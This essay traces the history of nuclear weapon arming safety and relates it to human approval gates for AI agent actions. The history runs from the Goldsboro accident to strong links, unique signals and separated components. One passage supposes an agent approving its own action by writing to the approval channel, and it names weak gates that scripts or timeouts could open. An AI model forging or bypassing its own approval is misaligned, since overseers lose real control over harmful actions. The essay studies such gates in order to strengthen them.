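# Binding Arming Signals to Deliberate Human Intent in Warheads and in AI Action Approval

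## Why a signal has to show that a person meant it

A nuclear warhead contains switches that keep electrical energy away from its detonators until arming signals arrive. In modern US designs, one of those signals has to begin with a deliberate human act, so that a fire, a crash or a wiring fault is very unlikely to arm the weapon. Designers adopted this requirement after a series of accidents showed that ordinary electrical signals were poor evidence that a person had decided to arm the weapon. Organisations that run AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks such as running code or making payments) now want a similar safeguard, so that an action that could do serious harm goes ahead only if a person decided that it should.

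### From missing parts to switches

The first US nuclear weapons were safe because they were incomplete until shortly before use. Technicians assembled the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs on the island of Tinian. According to *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011), a green plug still short-circuited the electrical system after assembly, until someone replaced it with a red plug that completed the circuit. Some later bombs had a removable capsule of nuclear material, which travelled in a separate container called a birdcage. A crew member usually inserted the capsule in the bomb bay during flight. A crash before then could set off the bomb's conventional explosive but could not cause a nuclear detonation.

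*The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) describes the drawbacks of this arrangement. Someone had to keep track of the capsules, workers received more radiation, and inserting a capsule in mid-flight could go wrong and was impossible in a ballistic missile. The United States therefore began moving in the late 1950s to sealed-pit weapons, which leave the factory with the nuclear material already in place. These needed less maintenance and were quicker to use. But everything required for a nuclear explosion now sat in one casing for the whole life of the weapon, so switches had to provide the safety that separation had provided.

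Environmental sensing devices and the ready/safe switch (some documents call it the arm/safe switch) took over. The sensing devices, mostly barometric switches and accelerometers, closed when they registered the pressure or acceleration of a real delivery. The ready/safe switch was supposed to represent the crew's decision. According to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, many of these switches had a small motor that turned them when it received a 28-volt signal from the aircraft. That voltage was supposed to appear only when a crew member set the cockpit control to arm, but a loose wire or a short circuit in the aircraft or the weapon could also supply it. So could a crew member who bumped the control or played with it out of boredom. The motor turned in every case because it responded to the voltage, whatever had caused it.

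Ready/safe switches operated inadvertently fairly often. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes an internal film from Sandia National Laboratories, which integrates US nuclear weapons into working systems. In the film, safety engineers mention "some 30-some incidents" of this kind.

### Goldsboro, 1961

Shortly after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52G bomber carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina. It was on airborne alert, which meant keeping armed bombers flying in case of war. *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961), which a Sandia investigator wrote the following month, describes the sequence of events. During refuelling over the Atlantic, the tanker crew noticed fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing. The pilot was burning off fuel over the ocean when the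 leak became a rupture, and the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in about two minutes. He turned for the base and began a practice landing at roughly 10,000 feet to check that he still had control, but found that he did not. Five of the eight people on board survived, and the crew reported that the bomb switches had all been at safe when they bailed out.

The first bomb then went through nearly every step it would have over a target. Safing pins held its arming rods in place, and the crew could pull the pins with a lanyard from the cockpit. The disintegrating aircraft pulled them instead. As the bomb fell away, the rods came out and started a generator that gave the bomb internal power. The parachute opened, the barometric switch closed, the timer ran its full cycle, and the low-voltage and high-voltage batteries fired. At impact a crush switch delivered the firing signal, according to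 a 1987 Sandia review that Wellerstein quotes. The arm/safe switch inside the bomb was still set to safe and blocked the detonation. The recovery team found the bomb upright, with its nose 18 inches into the soil and its parachute in the trees.

The second bomb's parachute did not open, so the bomb hit the ground before its timer had finished or its high-voltage battery could fire. It buried itself at least 15 feet deep. When investigators recovered its arm/safe switch, the indicator read "arm". They took the switch apart and concluded that the impact had turned the indicator and wrecked the mechanism behind it, but that the contacts had never moved to the armed position. This bomb was not close to a nuclear detonation, but the crash alone had produced the reading that was supposed to result from a crew member's decision.

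The sources conflict on two details. The 1987 review states that the second bomb's conventional explosive detonated. The first people to reach the site also thought so, because of the crater. The 1961 investigators had better evidence and rejected the idea, because they found the bomb's parts together in the hole. The sources also differ on which device prevented a nuclear explosion. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, credits the T-249, a control box in the aircraft. The accident report credits the switch in the bomb, which the crew operated from that box. Investigators found only fragments of the T-249 boxes, and they inferred from the state of the bombs that the controls had been set to safe.

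The 1961 report concluded that the safety features of both bombs had behaved normally, but Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, reached a very different judgement in an October 1969 memo titled *Goldsboro Revisited, or How I Learned to Mistrust the H-Bomb*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), Jones counted four safety mechanisms in the bomb, of which one had no effect in the air and two were defeated by the break-up of the aircraft. That left what he called a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" between the country and a catastrophe. Had the switch shorted, he wrote, it could have been "bad news — in spades", as quoted in The Commercial Dispatch's *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013). He expected a B-52 that came apart in flight to release its bombs in "a near normal fashion", and he judged the Mark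 39 inadequately safe for airborne alert.

Jones seems to have the stronger argument. The bomb worked as designed, but the design relied on a switch known to operate by accident, and Jones pointed to weapons that had flown with the switch enabled because of shorted wires or human error. It is harder to say how close the bomb came to exploding, because nobody knows how likely a short circuit was in that break-up. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told a meeting in 1963 that "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted an explosion.

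The accident also exposed a limit of sensors. As Donnell puts it, a bomb that falls by accident experiences essentially the same environment as one that a crew drops on purpose. The first bomb's barometric switch and timer did not malfunction, since the bomb had left the aircraft and was falling under a parachute. More accurate sensors of the same kind would have given the same result, because they could not have detected whether anyone wanted the bomb to fall.

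One remedy was a second cockpit control, the T-380 or "war-peace" switch, which required another crew member "to affirm intent" before the aircraft could release an armed bomb (National Security Archive, 2022). The Goldsboro aircraft already had one. A second switch helps protect against one person's mistake or impulse, but much less against a short circuit between the cockpit and the bomb, because the same plain voltage still turns the same motor.

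### Always, never, and how often

Weapon designers must meet a requirement they call "always/never". According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a weapon must work every time the President orders its use against a target, and must not explode under any other circumstances. These requirements conflict because every added safeguard can fail and keep the weapon from working when it should. Weaver reports that the Army resisted environmental sensing devices on missile warheads in the late 1950s for this reason. A 1959 Sandia study called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages".

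For some years there was no agreement on the percentages. Some agencies calculated the chance of a nuclear explosion on the assumption that an accident had already happened, while others multiplied in the chance of the accident. A stated probability might refer to one weapon or to all of them, and to a year or to a lifetime. Carl Walske, the senior Pentagon official for atomic energy, settled the matter in a letter of 14 March 1968. The Walske criteria, which remain essentially the US standard, set two limits on the probability of a premature nuclear detonation:

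- In normal environments, meaning expected storage and operation, it must not exceed one in a billion (1 in 10⁹) per weapon lifetime.
- In abnormal environments, meaning accident conditions such as fire, crash or stray electricity, in which a weapon need not work but must stay safe, it must not exceed one in a million (1 in 10⁶) per accident or exposure.

The second limit assumes an accident has happened, so a designer can't meet it by relying on careful pilots. Both limits apply only "prior to receipt" of the signal that prepares the weapon for arming. If something other than a decision can produce that signal, a weapon could meet both limits and still be dangerous. Wolfgang notes that in Walske's letter the signal was the acceleration of launch, which is a physical condition and doesn't directly show anyone's intent.

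Sandia formed a safety group at about the same time and began testing how components behave in accidents. In the tests, circuit boards melted and made new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched, and mechanical impact forced switches closed. These results contradicted designers' assumptions, such as that soldered joints would come open in a fire or that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon. The engineers displayed the burnt hardware to Sandia's managers and visiting defence officials. Nobody could list every way stray energy might reach a switch, so the engineers looked for a switch that stray energy would not affect.

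The result was the strong link, a safety switch that blocks arming energy until it receives its unique signal. A unique signal is a fixed sequence of two kinds of event, such as long and short electrical pulses, designed so that accidents are very unlikely to produce it. One wrong event locks the strong link in the safe position. Modern US weapons have two independent strong links. One responds to a signal that indicates human intent, and the other to a signal that depends on the weapon's trajectory. The weapon is not allowed to store the pattern for the intent signal, so a person has to enter it. Donnell calls this an "unambiguous indication of human intent", which is true only if nothing except a deliberate act can put the pattern into the system.

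### When an AI agent requests an action

An AI model by itself produces output such as text. It becomes an agent when surrounding software lets it make tool calls, which are structured messages that name an operation for other software to execute and give its inputs. Many operations also need a credential, which is a key, token or password that lets its holder act on a system. A database that receives a delete command with a valid credential will normally delete the data, whatever the reason for the command.

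Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce its cloud-computing bill. The agent finds a database named "orders_old" that no application has read for three months, and it issues a tool call to delete it. The company requires human approval for deletions, so the software holds the call and sends an approval request to an engineer's phone, showing the database's name and two buttons. The engineer is the approver, and the gate is the component that blocks the deletion unless a valid approval arrives. The approval path is everything between the agent's request and the execution or refusal of the action. The engineer is on her way to a meeting, sees the word "old", and taps "approve". The database held the only copy of records the company needs for a tax audit.

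In a crude design, the gate opens whenever it receives a message with a field called "approved" set to "true". That message has the same weakness as the 28-volt signal. The engineer's tap produces it, but so might a script that accepts every prompt, a setting that approves requests after ten minutes without an answer, or the agent itself, if it can write to the same channel.

A digital signature is a much better signal. It is a value computed from data with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the engineer's phone signs the deletion request, the gate can verify that the phone's key signed exactly that request, so a stray "true" no longer opens the gate. But the signature does not establish that a human touch triggered the signing, that the phone displayed the data it signed, or that the engineer thought about the request.

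### Three claims behind "a human approved it"

People who say that a human approved an agent's action may be claiming any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim a signal can support is that a person acted. Somebody touched a device or entered a code, and software could not have produced the same signal alone. This rules out a short circuit or a script, but not the bored crew member, who did move the control.

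An approval path may also be meant to show that the person was approving this specific action. The engineer's approval should release one deletion of "orders_old", not a second deletion next week or the deletion of another database whose name was swapped in after she looked. Evidence for this has to connect what she saw, what her device signed and what the gate executed.

The hardest claim to establish is that the person understood the action and meant to approve it. The evidence for this concerns the approver more than the equipment. It includes what she knew about the database, what the request told her, whether she had time to check, and how many similar requests she had already approved that day. The deletion of "orders_old" could satisfy the other two claims, with a real touch and a valid signature over the right name, and still fail this one.

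## Making the arming signal come only from a person

A strong link lets arming energy through when it receives its unique signal, whatever sent the signal. If a computer in the aircraft stored a copy of the pattern and a fire caused the computer to transmit it, the strong link would respond as it would to the crew. A well-chosen pattern therefore protects the weapon only if the designers also control where the pattern can come from.

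*The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1992), a Sandia report, divides the safety goal in two. The weapon itself must prevent a nuclear detonation if it has not received the unique signal pattern, both in normal conditions and in accidents. The rest of the system (the aircraft, missile or ground equipment) must not deliver the pattern to the weapon without "deliberate, precise human actions". This second objective depends heavily on the controls where an operator enters the signal. Careless design there could undermine all the other safety work, since a weapon system "can be no safer than its least safe element".

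### Intent and trajectory subsystems

In an intent subsystem, a person enters the unique signal directly. In a trajectory subsystem, sensors detect the conditions of flight, and equipment then generates or releases the signal.

A bomber crew on a real mission would use both the intent signal and the trajectory signal. A crew member enters the intent signal at a control panel, and it travels through the aircraft to one strong link. After the crew releases the bomb, its sensors detect the physical conditions created by the fall, and the other strong link receives the trajectory signal. A person causes this signal too, but only indirectly, by releasing the bomb.

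Spray and Cooper insist that every safety subsystem must trace back to an operator's deliberate action. In their view, the two labels only indicate how directly that action produces the signal. For a trajectory subsystem, they therefore treat both the flight conditions that produce the signal and the launch or release command that leads to those conditions as critical to safety. Both must meet stringent requirements.

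Strict requirements on the release command make it less likely that a fault will drop a bomb, but they don't help when a bomb tears loose without a command, as at Goldsboro. An intent subsystem avoids this problem because its signal doesn't depend on the environment. Spray and Cooper name this independence as its advantage.

The trajectory subsystem still protects against a different mistake, such as a crew member entering the intent signal while the aircraft is on the runway. The bomb is not falling, so the trajectory signal should be absent. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2020) requires both kinds of evidence. Only human intent may initiate the signal for prearming, the step that prepares a weapon so that later signals can arm it. The arming system must also include a device that senses the environment or trajectory, and it needs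 a positive indication that the weapon has completely separated from the aircraft or launch facility.

### Requirements where the operator enters the signal

Spray and Cooper call the place where the operator acts the human/machine interface. It must prevent an accident or an operator's slip from entering the signal, which is in tension with the need to let an operator enter it easily and reliably on purpose.

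The console's electronics and the equipment between the console and the weapon may be ordinary hardware, built for normal conditions, and nobody can predict how it will behave in a fire. Designers therefore cannot count on that equipment to stop a signal once someone has entered it. Spray and Cooper state as a basic premise that entering the signal immediately removes the protection that the subsystem provides in accidents. The interface has to keep the signal out until the moment of use, and Spray and Cooper give six requirements for doing so.

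The first is vital information separation. All the information needed to generate the pattern has to stay outside the weapon system until someone wants to enable the strong link, and the physical separation should be "significant and obvious". "Vital" means that the separated information must match the pattern event for event. Suppose a designer stored all but the last event in the console and left the operator to supply that one. Each event has only two possibilities, so if an accident released the stored part, one more correct event would complete the pattern. The weapon's safety would hardly depend on the operator's deliberate act.

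The second requirement forbids pre-storage, which means keeping a copy of the authorising information inside the system before a person has supplied it. This addresses a different error from the first requirement. A designer can lock the original pattern away and still leave a copy in the console, perhaps to test the equipment or to check what the operator enters. If a fault transmits that copy, locking away the original gives no protection. Spray and Cooper therefore rule out any form of stored knowledge of the correct pattern within the interface.

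The third requirement rules out "fail-arm concepts", in which the console holds the pattern and a circuit detects an accidental entry and blocks its transmission. The blocking circuit could fail in the same fire that released the pattern, and the signal would then go through. Keeping the pattern out of the console is more dependable because it doesn't rely on working electronics, and a fire cannot release a pattern that was never there. Checks on entries are still useful in ordinary operation. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) requires software to identify incorrect operator entries and report them promptly. Spray and Cooper object to relying on such checks in an accident.

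Under the fourth requirement, the interface must clearly mark the safety-critical function and show whether anyone has entered the signal. The indication should be highly visible and continuous, and it should reveal tampering. One example is a seal wire, which breaks when somebody operates the control it secures. If the wire is intact, the next crew can see that nobody has used the control, even when the electronic displays are off. Spray and Cooper intend this to protect against a curious colleague, not a determined adversary.

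The fourth requirement also calls for mechanical protection, so that an inattentive operator does not enter the signal by bumping or pressing something. Spray and Cooper consider it more important, though, that the design resist accidents. A button cover prevents unintended presses, but it does not protect against wires melting together behind the panel.

The last two requirements are that the operator should be able to enter the signal quickly and accurately, and should then have high confidence that it is correct. Both belong to the "always" half of always/never, and they conflict with the first four. The easiest way to check an entry is to compare it with a stored copy, but pre-storage is banned. Typing a long pattern event by event would make mistakes likely, and shortened keyboard codes create other safety problems. The designers needed a way to supply the whole pattern at once without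 keeping any of it in the console.

### The separated component

The separated component is meant to ensure that the arming signal comes only from a person. It is a removable object that holds the unique signal's pattern and stays apart from the weapon system until a person inserts it. Spray and Cooper suggest several forms, including a plug or key containing read-only memory, a tape cassette, a smart card and a printed bar code. The choice of technology matters little as long as the object holds every event in the signal in the correct order.

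When the crew is going to use the weapon, an operator inserts the component into a reader. Inserting it or pressing an "enter" button starts the process. The reader goes through the events on the component one at a time, in order, translating each into the form used on the line to the weapon and sending it before moving to the next.

The reader cannot produce the signal alone because it has no stored pattern of events to follow. A damaged reader might send pulses, but it would have no information about their correct order. This holds only if the reader contains no copy of the pattern and does not buffer, which means collecting several events in memory before sending them. A reader that first copied the whole component into memory could still hold the pattern after the operator removed the component. A simple bar-code reader that sends each bar as it reads it would avoid this problem.

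With this arrangement, far less equipment has to be trustworthy in an accident. The "enter" button is not critical to safety, because pressing it with no component inserted sends nothing useful. Designers also don't have to predict how the reader will behave in a fire. They need to make it work in normal conditions and follow the rules for handling the signal.

The drawback is that this design depends more on what people do with the component. A crew that left it in the reader to save time would remove the separation, even if all the equipment worked as designed. This is presumably one reason Spray and Cooper want the separation to be obvious, since anyone can see whether a slot is empty.

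Current Air Force rules preserve the same idea. The Department of the Air Force design manual requires the information for generating the signal to be "physically unavailable" to the signal generator until it is needed, and requires the system to erase that information after transmission. Under the department's software manual, software may assemble the signal only as a result of operator action. After transmission, it must overwrite the memory that held the signal with an unrelated value. Software may not repair a damaged signal except through general mathematical error correction. The manual gives no reason for this last rule, but a program that could fix any wrong signal would need access to the correct one.

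The software manual forbids source code and configuration files from containing the pattern "in a directly usable form". This could be misread as allowing a designer to store a scrambled copy together with the means to unscramble it. Doing so would breach the design manual, because the information would be available inside the system before anyone had acted. Under the design manual, Air Force certifiers must use the most stringent criterion when several apply to the same safety issue.

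The design manual also says that existing systems do not have to be modified solely to meet newer criteria. The rules therefore show what the Air Force requires of new designs, not necessarily how every weapon in service works.

### When a crew enables a weapon and then turns back

Separation becomes harder to maintain if a bomber crew receives an order, enters the intent signal, and is then recalled. The aircraft has to fly home and land with the weapon on board. If the signal had already operated the strong link, the weapon would land without one of its two main safeguards.

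Spray and Cooper describe a weapon that deals with this with a buffer, a memory that holds the intent signal before it reaches the strong link. The strong link stays in its safe position while the weapon is on the aircraft. After release, the weapon retrieves the signal's events from the buffer and sends them to the strong link. If the crew aborts the mission, the operator sends a re-safe command, and the weapon erases the buffer and fills it with a harmless "safe" pattern.

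Spray and Cooper include this design in an appendix on pitfalls and acknowledge that buffering is contrary to the unique-signal approach. Between the crew's entry and the re-safe command, the complete pattern is inside the weapon, so the buffer becomes critical to safety. They also class re-safing as an operation for normal conditions. It depends on working equipment, so nobody should count on it after a crash.

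The buffer is probably still better than sending the signal straight to the strong link, because it lets the crew re-safe the weapon. But it offers little protection if the aircraft breaks up before they do. The bomb might then detect what looks like a release while it still holds a valid intent signal. Entering the signal as late as the mission allows seems to be the safest practice.

The Air Force manuals make it easier to withdraw intent than to express it. The Department of the Air Force design manual requires prearming to be reversible until an aircraft releases its weapon or a ground-launched missile is committed to launch. If the crew's consent to prearming is lost, any prearming or release in progress must pause, and the system must inhibit release until the crew restores consent.

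The Department of the Air Force software manual requires two distinct human affirmations before the final irreversible step of launch or release, but only one human action to cancel. After a cancellation or an unrecoverable failure, the software must always try to send a safing command, even if the weapon is about to lose power, and must give that command priority over every other message. The manual says the speed at which a system processes the other critical signals is "not a safety concern". A late safing command may leave a weapon ready to arm after the crew has decided against using it, whereas the risk from a late arming signal is a spoiled mission.

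The same manual warns against systems that need a human action to prevent arming. Its example is one that automatically prearms a weapon unless the operator activates a switch. The signal would then show only that nobody had intervened, perhaps because the operator was asleep or had not noticed. An AI approval path that approves any request left unanswered for ten minutes has the same defect.

### Showing the weapon's state without storing the answer

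A crew will want to know whether a re-safe command worked, and whether the intent signal it entered arrived correctly, so that it can resend the signal if necessary. An obvious way to check is to store two reference patterns in the aircraft, one for "safe" and one for "enabled", and compare the buffer with each.

Storing the "enabled" pattern is pre-storage, whatever the reason, but storing the "safe" pattern is harmless because it cannot operate the strong link. Spray and Cooper identify two dangers in pre-storage. An accident might release the stored pattern to the strong link, and even if that never happened, the stored pattern would make multiple tries possible. A strong link that locks after one wrong event allows an accident only one attempt. But faulty equipment could in principle compare one candidate after another with the stored pattern, without touching the strong link, and send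 only the one that matched.

Their solution is to put the "enabled" reference in the separated component, next to the pattern itself. When the operator asks for the weapon's state, the weapon sends the contents of its buffer back to the console. The console first compares them with the "safe" reference, which it always holds. If they do not match, it can check for the enabled state only if someone has inserted the component. The operator sees one of three results:

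| Contents of the buffer | Component not inserted | Component inserted |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" pattern | Safe | Safe |
| "Enabled" pattern | Unknown | Enabled |
| Anything else | Unknown | Unknown |

The crew can therefore confirm at any time that the weapon is safe without bringing the vital information near the console. Confirming that the weapon is enabled does require the component, but the crew has normally just used it to enter the signal. Spray and Cooper say that this second check contributes to reliability, not safety, so designers may leave it out if the equipment is dependable enough. A result of "unknown" means only that the weapon is not in the expected state, not that it is dangerous.

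Designers in 1992 commonly used another method, which was to store the result of a one-way transform, a calculation that is easy to perform but very hard to reverse. The console can then compare transformed patterns without holding the pattern itself. Websites protect stored passwords in a similar way. Spray and Cooper call this method non-ideal. It requires showing that the transform really is irreversible, even in damaged equipment, which is difficult. It also leaves the second danger in place, because faulty equipment could test candidate patterns against the transformed version just as well.

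The Department of the Air Force design manual requires a way to monitor the weapon's state at any point up to release or launch. Any monitoring signal must differ from the arming signal, which reduces the risk that checking the weapon's state will change it. Aircraft must alert the crew if a weapon prearms without a normal command or if the system cannot positively determine that the weapon is safe. For ground-launched missiles, the manual forbids treating the absence of an "arm" signal as a "safe" signal. The signal could also be absent because a wire is broken.

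### What the signal proves

If a system meets these requirements, the arrival of the intent signal is strong evidence that somebody inserted the separated component and started the reader. The Department of the Air Force software manual likewise defines human intent as "the action of an authorized human" to engage a critical function. This definition is sensible for engineers because they can test whether equipment responds only to an action, but not what the person had in mind.

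The unique signal cannot show that the person sending it is authorized. According to Spray and Cooper, the pattern is usually fixed and unclassified. It contains no name, order or target, so a crew acting on a genuine presidential order, a crew deceived by a forged one and a technician who picked up the component and inserted it without permission would all send the same signal.

Other parts of the system have to supply the missing evidence. One is the permissive action link, a lock that needs a code sent through the chain of command. The Department of the Air Force design manual requires prearming to be separate from this kind of authorisation. For aircraft, it also tells safety evaluators to assume that the lock is already open and not to count it as protection against accidents, since an accident could happen after the crew has received the code.

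The manual also has separate requirements for people and targets. Aircraft with more than one crew member need separate consent controls, far enough apart that individuals have to act independently, although the manual allows a bypass before takeoff if one person will fly the combat mission alone. Guided weapons must check that they can reach an authorised target and must prevent a nuclear explosion if they can't. An aircraft that releases several nuclear weapons needs an unambiguous human act for each target. In the terms used earlier for AI approvals, the unique signal supports the claim that a person acted, but designers need other mechanisms to show that the person approved a specific action.

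The manual's numerical limits reflect the same division. The chance that faults and failures will inadvertently send the prearming signals must be below one in a million per aircraft or other delivery vehicle, over the system's lifetime in normal conditions. That limit covers equipment malfunctions, not the chance that a person will insert the component at the wrong time or for a bad reason. For people, the manual sets a count instead of a probability. Before authorised nuclear operations begin, no two independent human errors or unauthorised acts may be enough to prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon.

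## Carrying the signal through equipment that cannot be trusted

After an operator inserts the separated component, the unique signal still has to reach the strong link. Spray and Cooper call everything along that path the communication channel. It may be a single copper wire, or include several computers and a data bus that also carries unrelated messages. Nobody can predict how the channel will behave in an accident, as with the console.

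One approach would be to prove that every cable and computer in the channel behaves safely in an accident. Engineers would have to design each part with accidents in mind, test it, control how it was made, and repeat the work whenever someone modified the aircraft. Spray and Cooper consider this prohibitively expensive even for the first design. They also consider it impractical to insulate the wires to the strong link so well that stray electricity could never reach them.

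Sandia instead adopted a principle it calls incompatibility. Stray energy may reach the strong link, but the strong link responds only to a signal whose pattern stray energy is very unlikely to imitate. Engineers don't have to show that the channel responds safely to an accident, provided that the channel contains no part of the pattern and never holds more than one event at a time. Only the strong link and the source of the pattern have to behave predictably.

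### Why an unusual signal was not enough

An early idea, from the beginning of the 1970s, was the "forbidden format". Engineers would look for an electrical waveform or digital code that no device associated with nuclear weapons had ever used, then publish it with a warning against designing it into anything. The strong link would respond only to that signal.

Spray and Cooper give two reasons why this failed. Engineers would have had to show that nothing in the weapon system could produce the forbidden code in an accident, which was the work they were trying to avoid. They also could not identify, even for normal conditions, a code that no designer would ever want to use, and a single device that produced the code would remove the protection.

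In a related proposal, the strong link would respond to a start pulse and a stop pulse only if the interval between them was exactly right. The intervals between stray pulses depend on how components work, and the components change as people modify the system. If the intervals were random, few would match, but a part that happened to produce the correct interval might do so every time it malfunctioned.

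Both proposals show why engineers can't treat unknown behaviour as random. Spray and Cooper call behaviour random when all outcomes are equally likely and independent. Real equipment has tendencies that depend on which wires lie next to each other in a cable, which materials melt first, how the circuit boards are laid out and what the software does. In practice nobody can identify all these tendencies, but they still affect what happens.

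### A maze with no way back

The unique signal spreads the protection over many simple choices. Spray and Cooper compare it to a maze in which every junction offers two directions and nobody can go back, so one wrong turn ends the journey. Each event in the signal gives the direction at one junction and must not reveal the turns ahead.

Inside the strong link, steel teeth usually represent the correct route. Each correct event moves the mechanism forward one position, and a wrong one locks it. *Design and simulation of a unique signal mechanism* (1982) describes one such device that someone has to reset by hand after an incorrect pattern. An input that the mechanism registers as neither type of event has no effect.

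All of the signal's protection comes from the order of its events. The designers do not try to stop an accident from producing individual events. If a short pulse is an A and a long pulse is a B, a damaged aircraft may produce plenty of both. Spray and Cooper give the example of a voice circuit that becomes connected to the strong link's wires. Only the length of time the speaker held down the microphone key would matter, so "Yes!" and "No!" could both register as short pulses.

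### Choosing a sequence that accidents are unlikely to produce

Some sequences protect much better than others. If events A and B were equally likely and no event affected the next, every 24-event pattern, including an invented one of 23 A's followed by one B, would have the same chance of occurring, (1/2)²⁴, or about 6 in 100 million. Designers would then have no reason to prefer one pattern to another.

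But if a fault makes A's come up 23 times in 24, the chance of the same pattern rises to (23/24)²³ × (1/24), or about 1.6%. That is more than 250,000 times higher, and far above Sandia's limit of one in a thousand for the failure of each safety subsystem.

Designers can't prevent such a bias, but they can choose a pattern that makes it harmless. If the pattern has 12 A's and 12 B's, and the chance of an A at each event is p, the chance of producing the whole pattern is p¹²(1 − p)¹². This is greatest when p is one half, where it is about 6 in 100 million, so a fault that favours either type makes the correct pattern less likely. Spray and Cooper call a pattern with equal numbers of A's and B's event-wise balanced.

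This isn't sufficient, because one event may influence the next. A strictly alternating pattern (ABAB...) also has 12 of each type. Spray and Cooper imagine a live wire swinging between two other wires, one producing A's and the other B's. If the first event were an A, the swinging wire would produce the rest of the pattern with certainty.

The pattern therefore needs pair-wise balance as well. A sequence of 24 events contains 23 overlapping pairs, which should be divided nearly equally among AA, AB, BA and BB. To measure how well a pattern resists this kind of influence, Spray and Cooper take the first event as given and assume the most dangerous process in which each event depends only on the one before. In that process, each type of event follows another as often as it does in the pattern. For example, if B follows A half the time in the pattern, it also does so in the accident.

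Consider AABB repeated six times, another invented pattern. It contains six AA pairs, six AB pairs, five BA pairs and six BB pairs. The highest probability is

(6/12)⁶ × (6/12)⁶ × (5/11)⁵ × (6/11)⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷,

or about one in 8 million. The same method gives these results for the three patterns:

| Invented pattern | A and B equally likely, events independent | Worst bias, events independent | Worst case if each event can depend on the one before |
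|---|---|---|---|
| 23 A's, then one B | 6 in 100 million | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| AB repeated 12 times | 6 in 100 million | 6 in 100 million | Certain |
| AABB repeated six times | 6 in 100 million | 6 in 100 million | 1 in 8 million |

Spray and Cooper warn that the calculated figure is not an absolute probability, and the pattern AABB repeated shows why. A faulty circuit whose output depended on the last two events could produce this pattern every time, by sending a B after AA or AB and an A after BB or BA. The formula misses this because it accounts for only the previous event. The figure is mainly useful for comparing patterns.

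Cooper (2002), in *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment*, estimated that other forms of dependence could raise a probability of one in 8 million to about one in 40,000. That is still well below one in a thousand, but it removes much of the apparent margin. Sandia National Laboratories' *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission* describes such probability estimates as deceptive because the result depends on what other traffic the channel is carrying.

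Designers therefore add rules based on how faulty equipment tends to behave. Natural processes often continue once they have started, so a pattern must not contain more than four identical events in a row. The A's and B's should fall into groups of different sizes, and the pattern should not be periodic, symmetrical or full of repeated strings. A pattern that repeats AABB breaks these rules despite its good score.

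About 16.8 million sequences of 24 events are possible, but Cooper reports that only several dozen pass the initial screening. Fewer than two dozen are usable together, because a fault that produces one weapon's sequence must not make another weapon's sequence more likely.

Experienced staff can also reject a pattern merely because something about it bothers them. Cooper has a good argument for allowing this. He presents a pattern that is balanced in events and pairs and does about as well as patterns in service on several other measures of randomness, yet a common five-stage circuit can generate all but one of its events.

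In *Unique Signal Mathematical Analysis Task Group FY03 Status Report*, Cooper, Johnston and colleagues (2003) examined the patterns in service. They concluded that circuits of this type posed a minimal risk, but that the patterns were "not as invulnerable" to dependent processes as engineers had thought. The finding supports Spray and Cooper's decision to choose 24 events partly by engineering judgement, and not from the probability formula alone, to leave a margin for unrecognised weaknesses.

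Using only two types of event also limits the harm when events depend on each other. Cooper compares ABCD, which uses four types, with ABBBABAA, which uses two. If events are random, an accident has a one in 256 chance of producing either pattern. If each event can depend on the one before, the chance can rise to one in four for ABCD, because each letter in it has only one possible successor, but is at most one in 216 for ABBBABAA.

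### Three rules for the channel

This arithmetic applies only if an accident has to produce the 24 events separately. Cooper illustrates this with a roulette wheel. If one of 2²⁴ sectors represents the whole correct pattern, a single spin could select it, and nobody can say how unlikely that is without knowing how the wheel is balanced. If the wheel has only two sectors, A and B, producing the pattern takes 24 spins, and any bias towards A makes the 12 B's harder to get.

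Spray and Cooper give three rules to preserve this separation:

1. The channel must carry each event individually.
2. The channel must contain no stored knowledge of the correct pattern.
3. The channel must process every event in the same way.

Stan Spray, who co-wrote the report, explained the need for individual events with a telephone analogy, which Cooper retells. Suppose a critical message is the word "Albuquerque" and a crossed line might deliver another conversation to the receiver. Nobody can prevent other callers from saying "Albuquerque". But if the sender makes eleven calls and gives one letter in each, unrelated conversations could produce the message only by reaching the receiver eleven times with the right letter each time.

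A plain wire follows this rule naturally, since pulses travel along it one after another and can't change places. Computers may break it because they handle information in larger units, such as a word of memory, a message or a block of encrypted data, which may hold several events or even the whole pattern. If one word in memory held all 24 events, a computer that fetched that word by mistake could send the entire signal. Spray and Cooper therefore allow only one event in the largest unit that the equipment processes at once.

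By the mid-1980s, communications engineers were tempted to pack several events into each word or message because it was more efficient. Cooper records that Sandia reviewed the question and stated in 1989 that the 24 events "need to be sent as one event per message". Sending 24 short messages hardly affects a modern data bus.

Stored knowledge of the correct pattern can act as a filter as well as a source of that pattern. In an accident, equipment that recognises and discards wrong patterns would keep them from reaching the strong link and locking it, so the filter removes a protection even though it may look like an extra one. Spray and Cooper suggest asking what would have to change if the weapon used a different pattern. Any part of the channel that would need changing contains knowledge of the present one.

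A channel that treats every event alike can't count events or label them with their positions. If each event carried a number, a memory device could put a jumbled set back into the correct order, and the protection depends entirely on that order.

These rules allow ordinary reliability measures. A transmitter may send the same event several times, with a one-bit flag that changes only when a new event begins, so that the receiver can tell a repeat from the next event. Error correction may also turn a damaged event into whichever type it more closely resembles, but it must use the same method at every position, because a table listing the correct event for each position would contain the entire sequence.

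### The keyboard that supplied much of the answer

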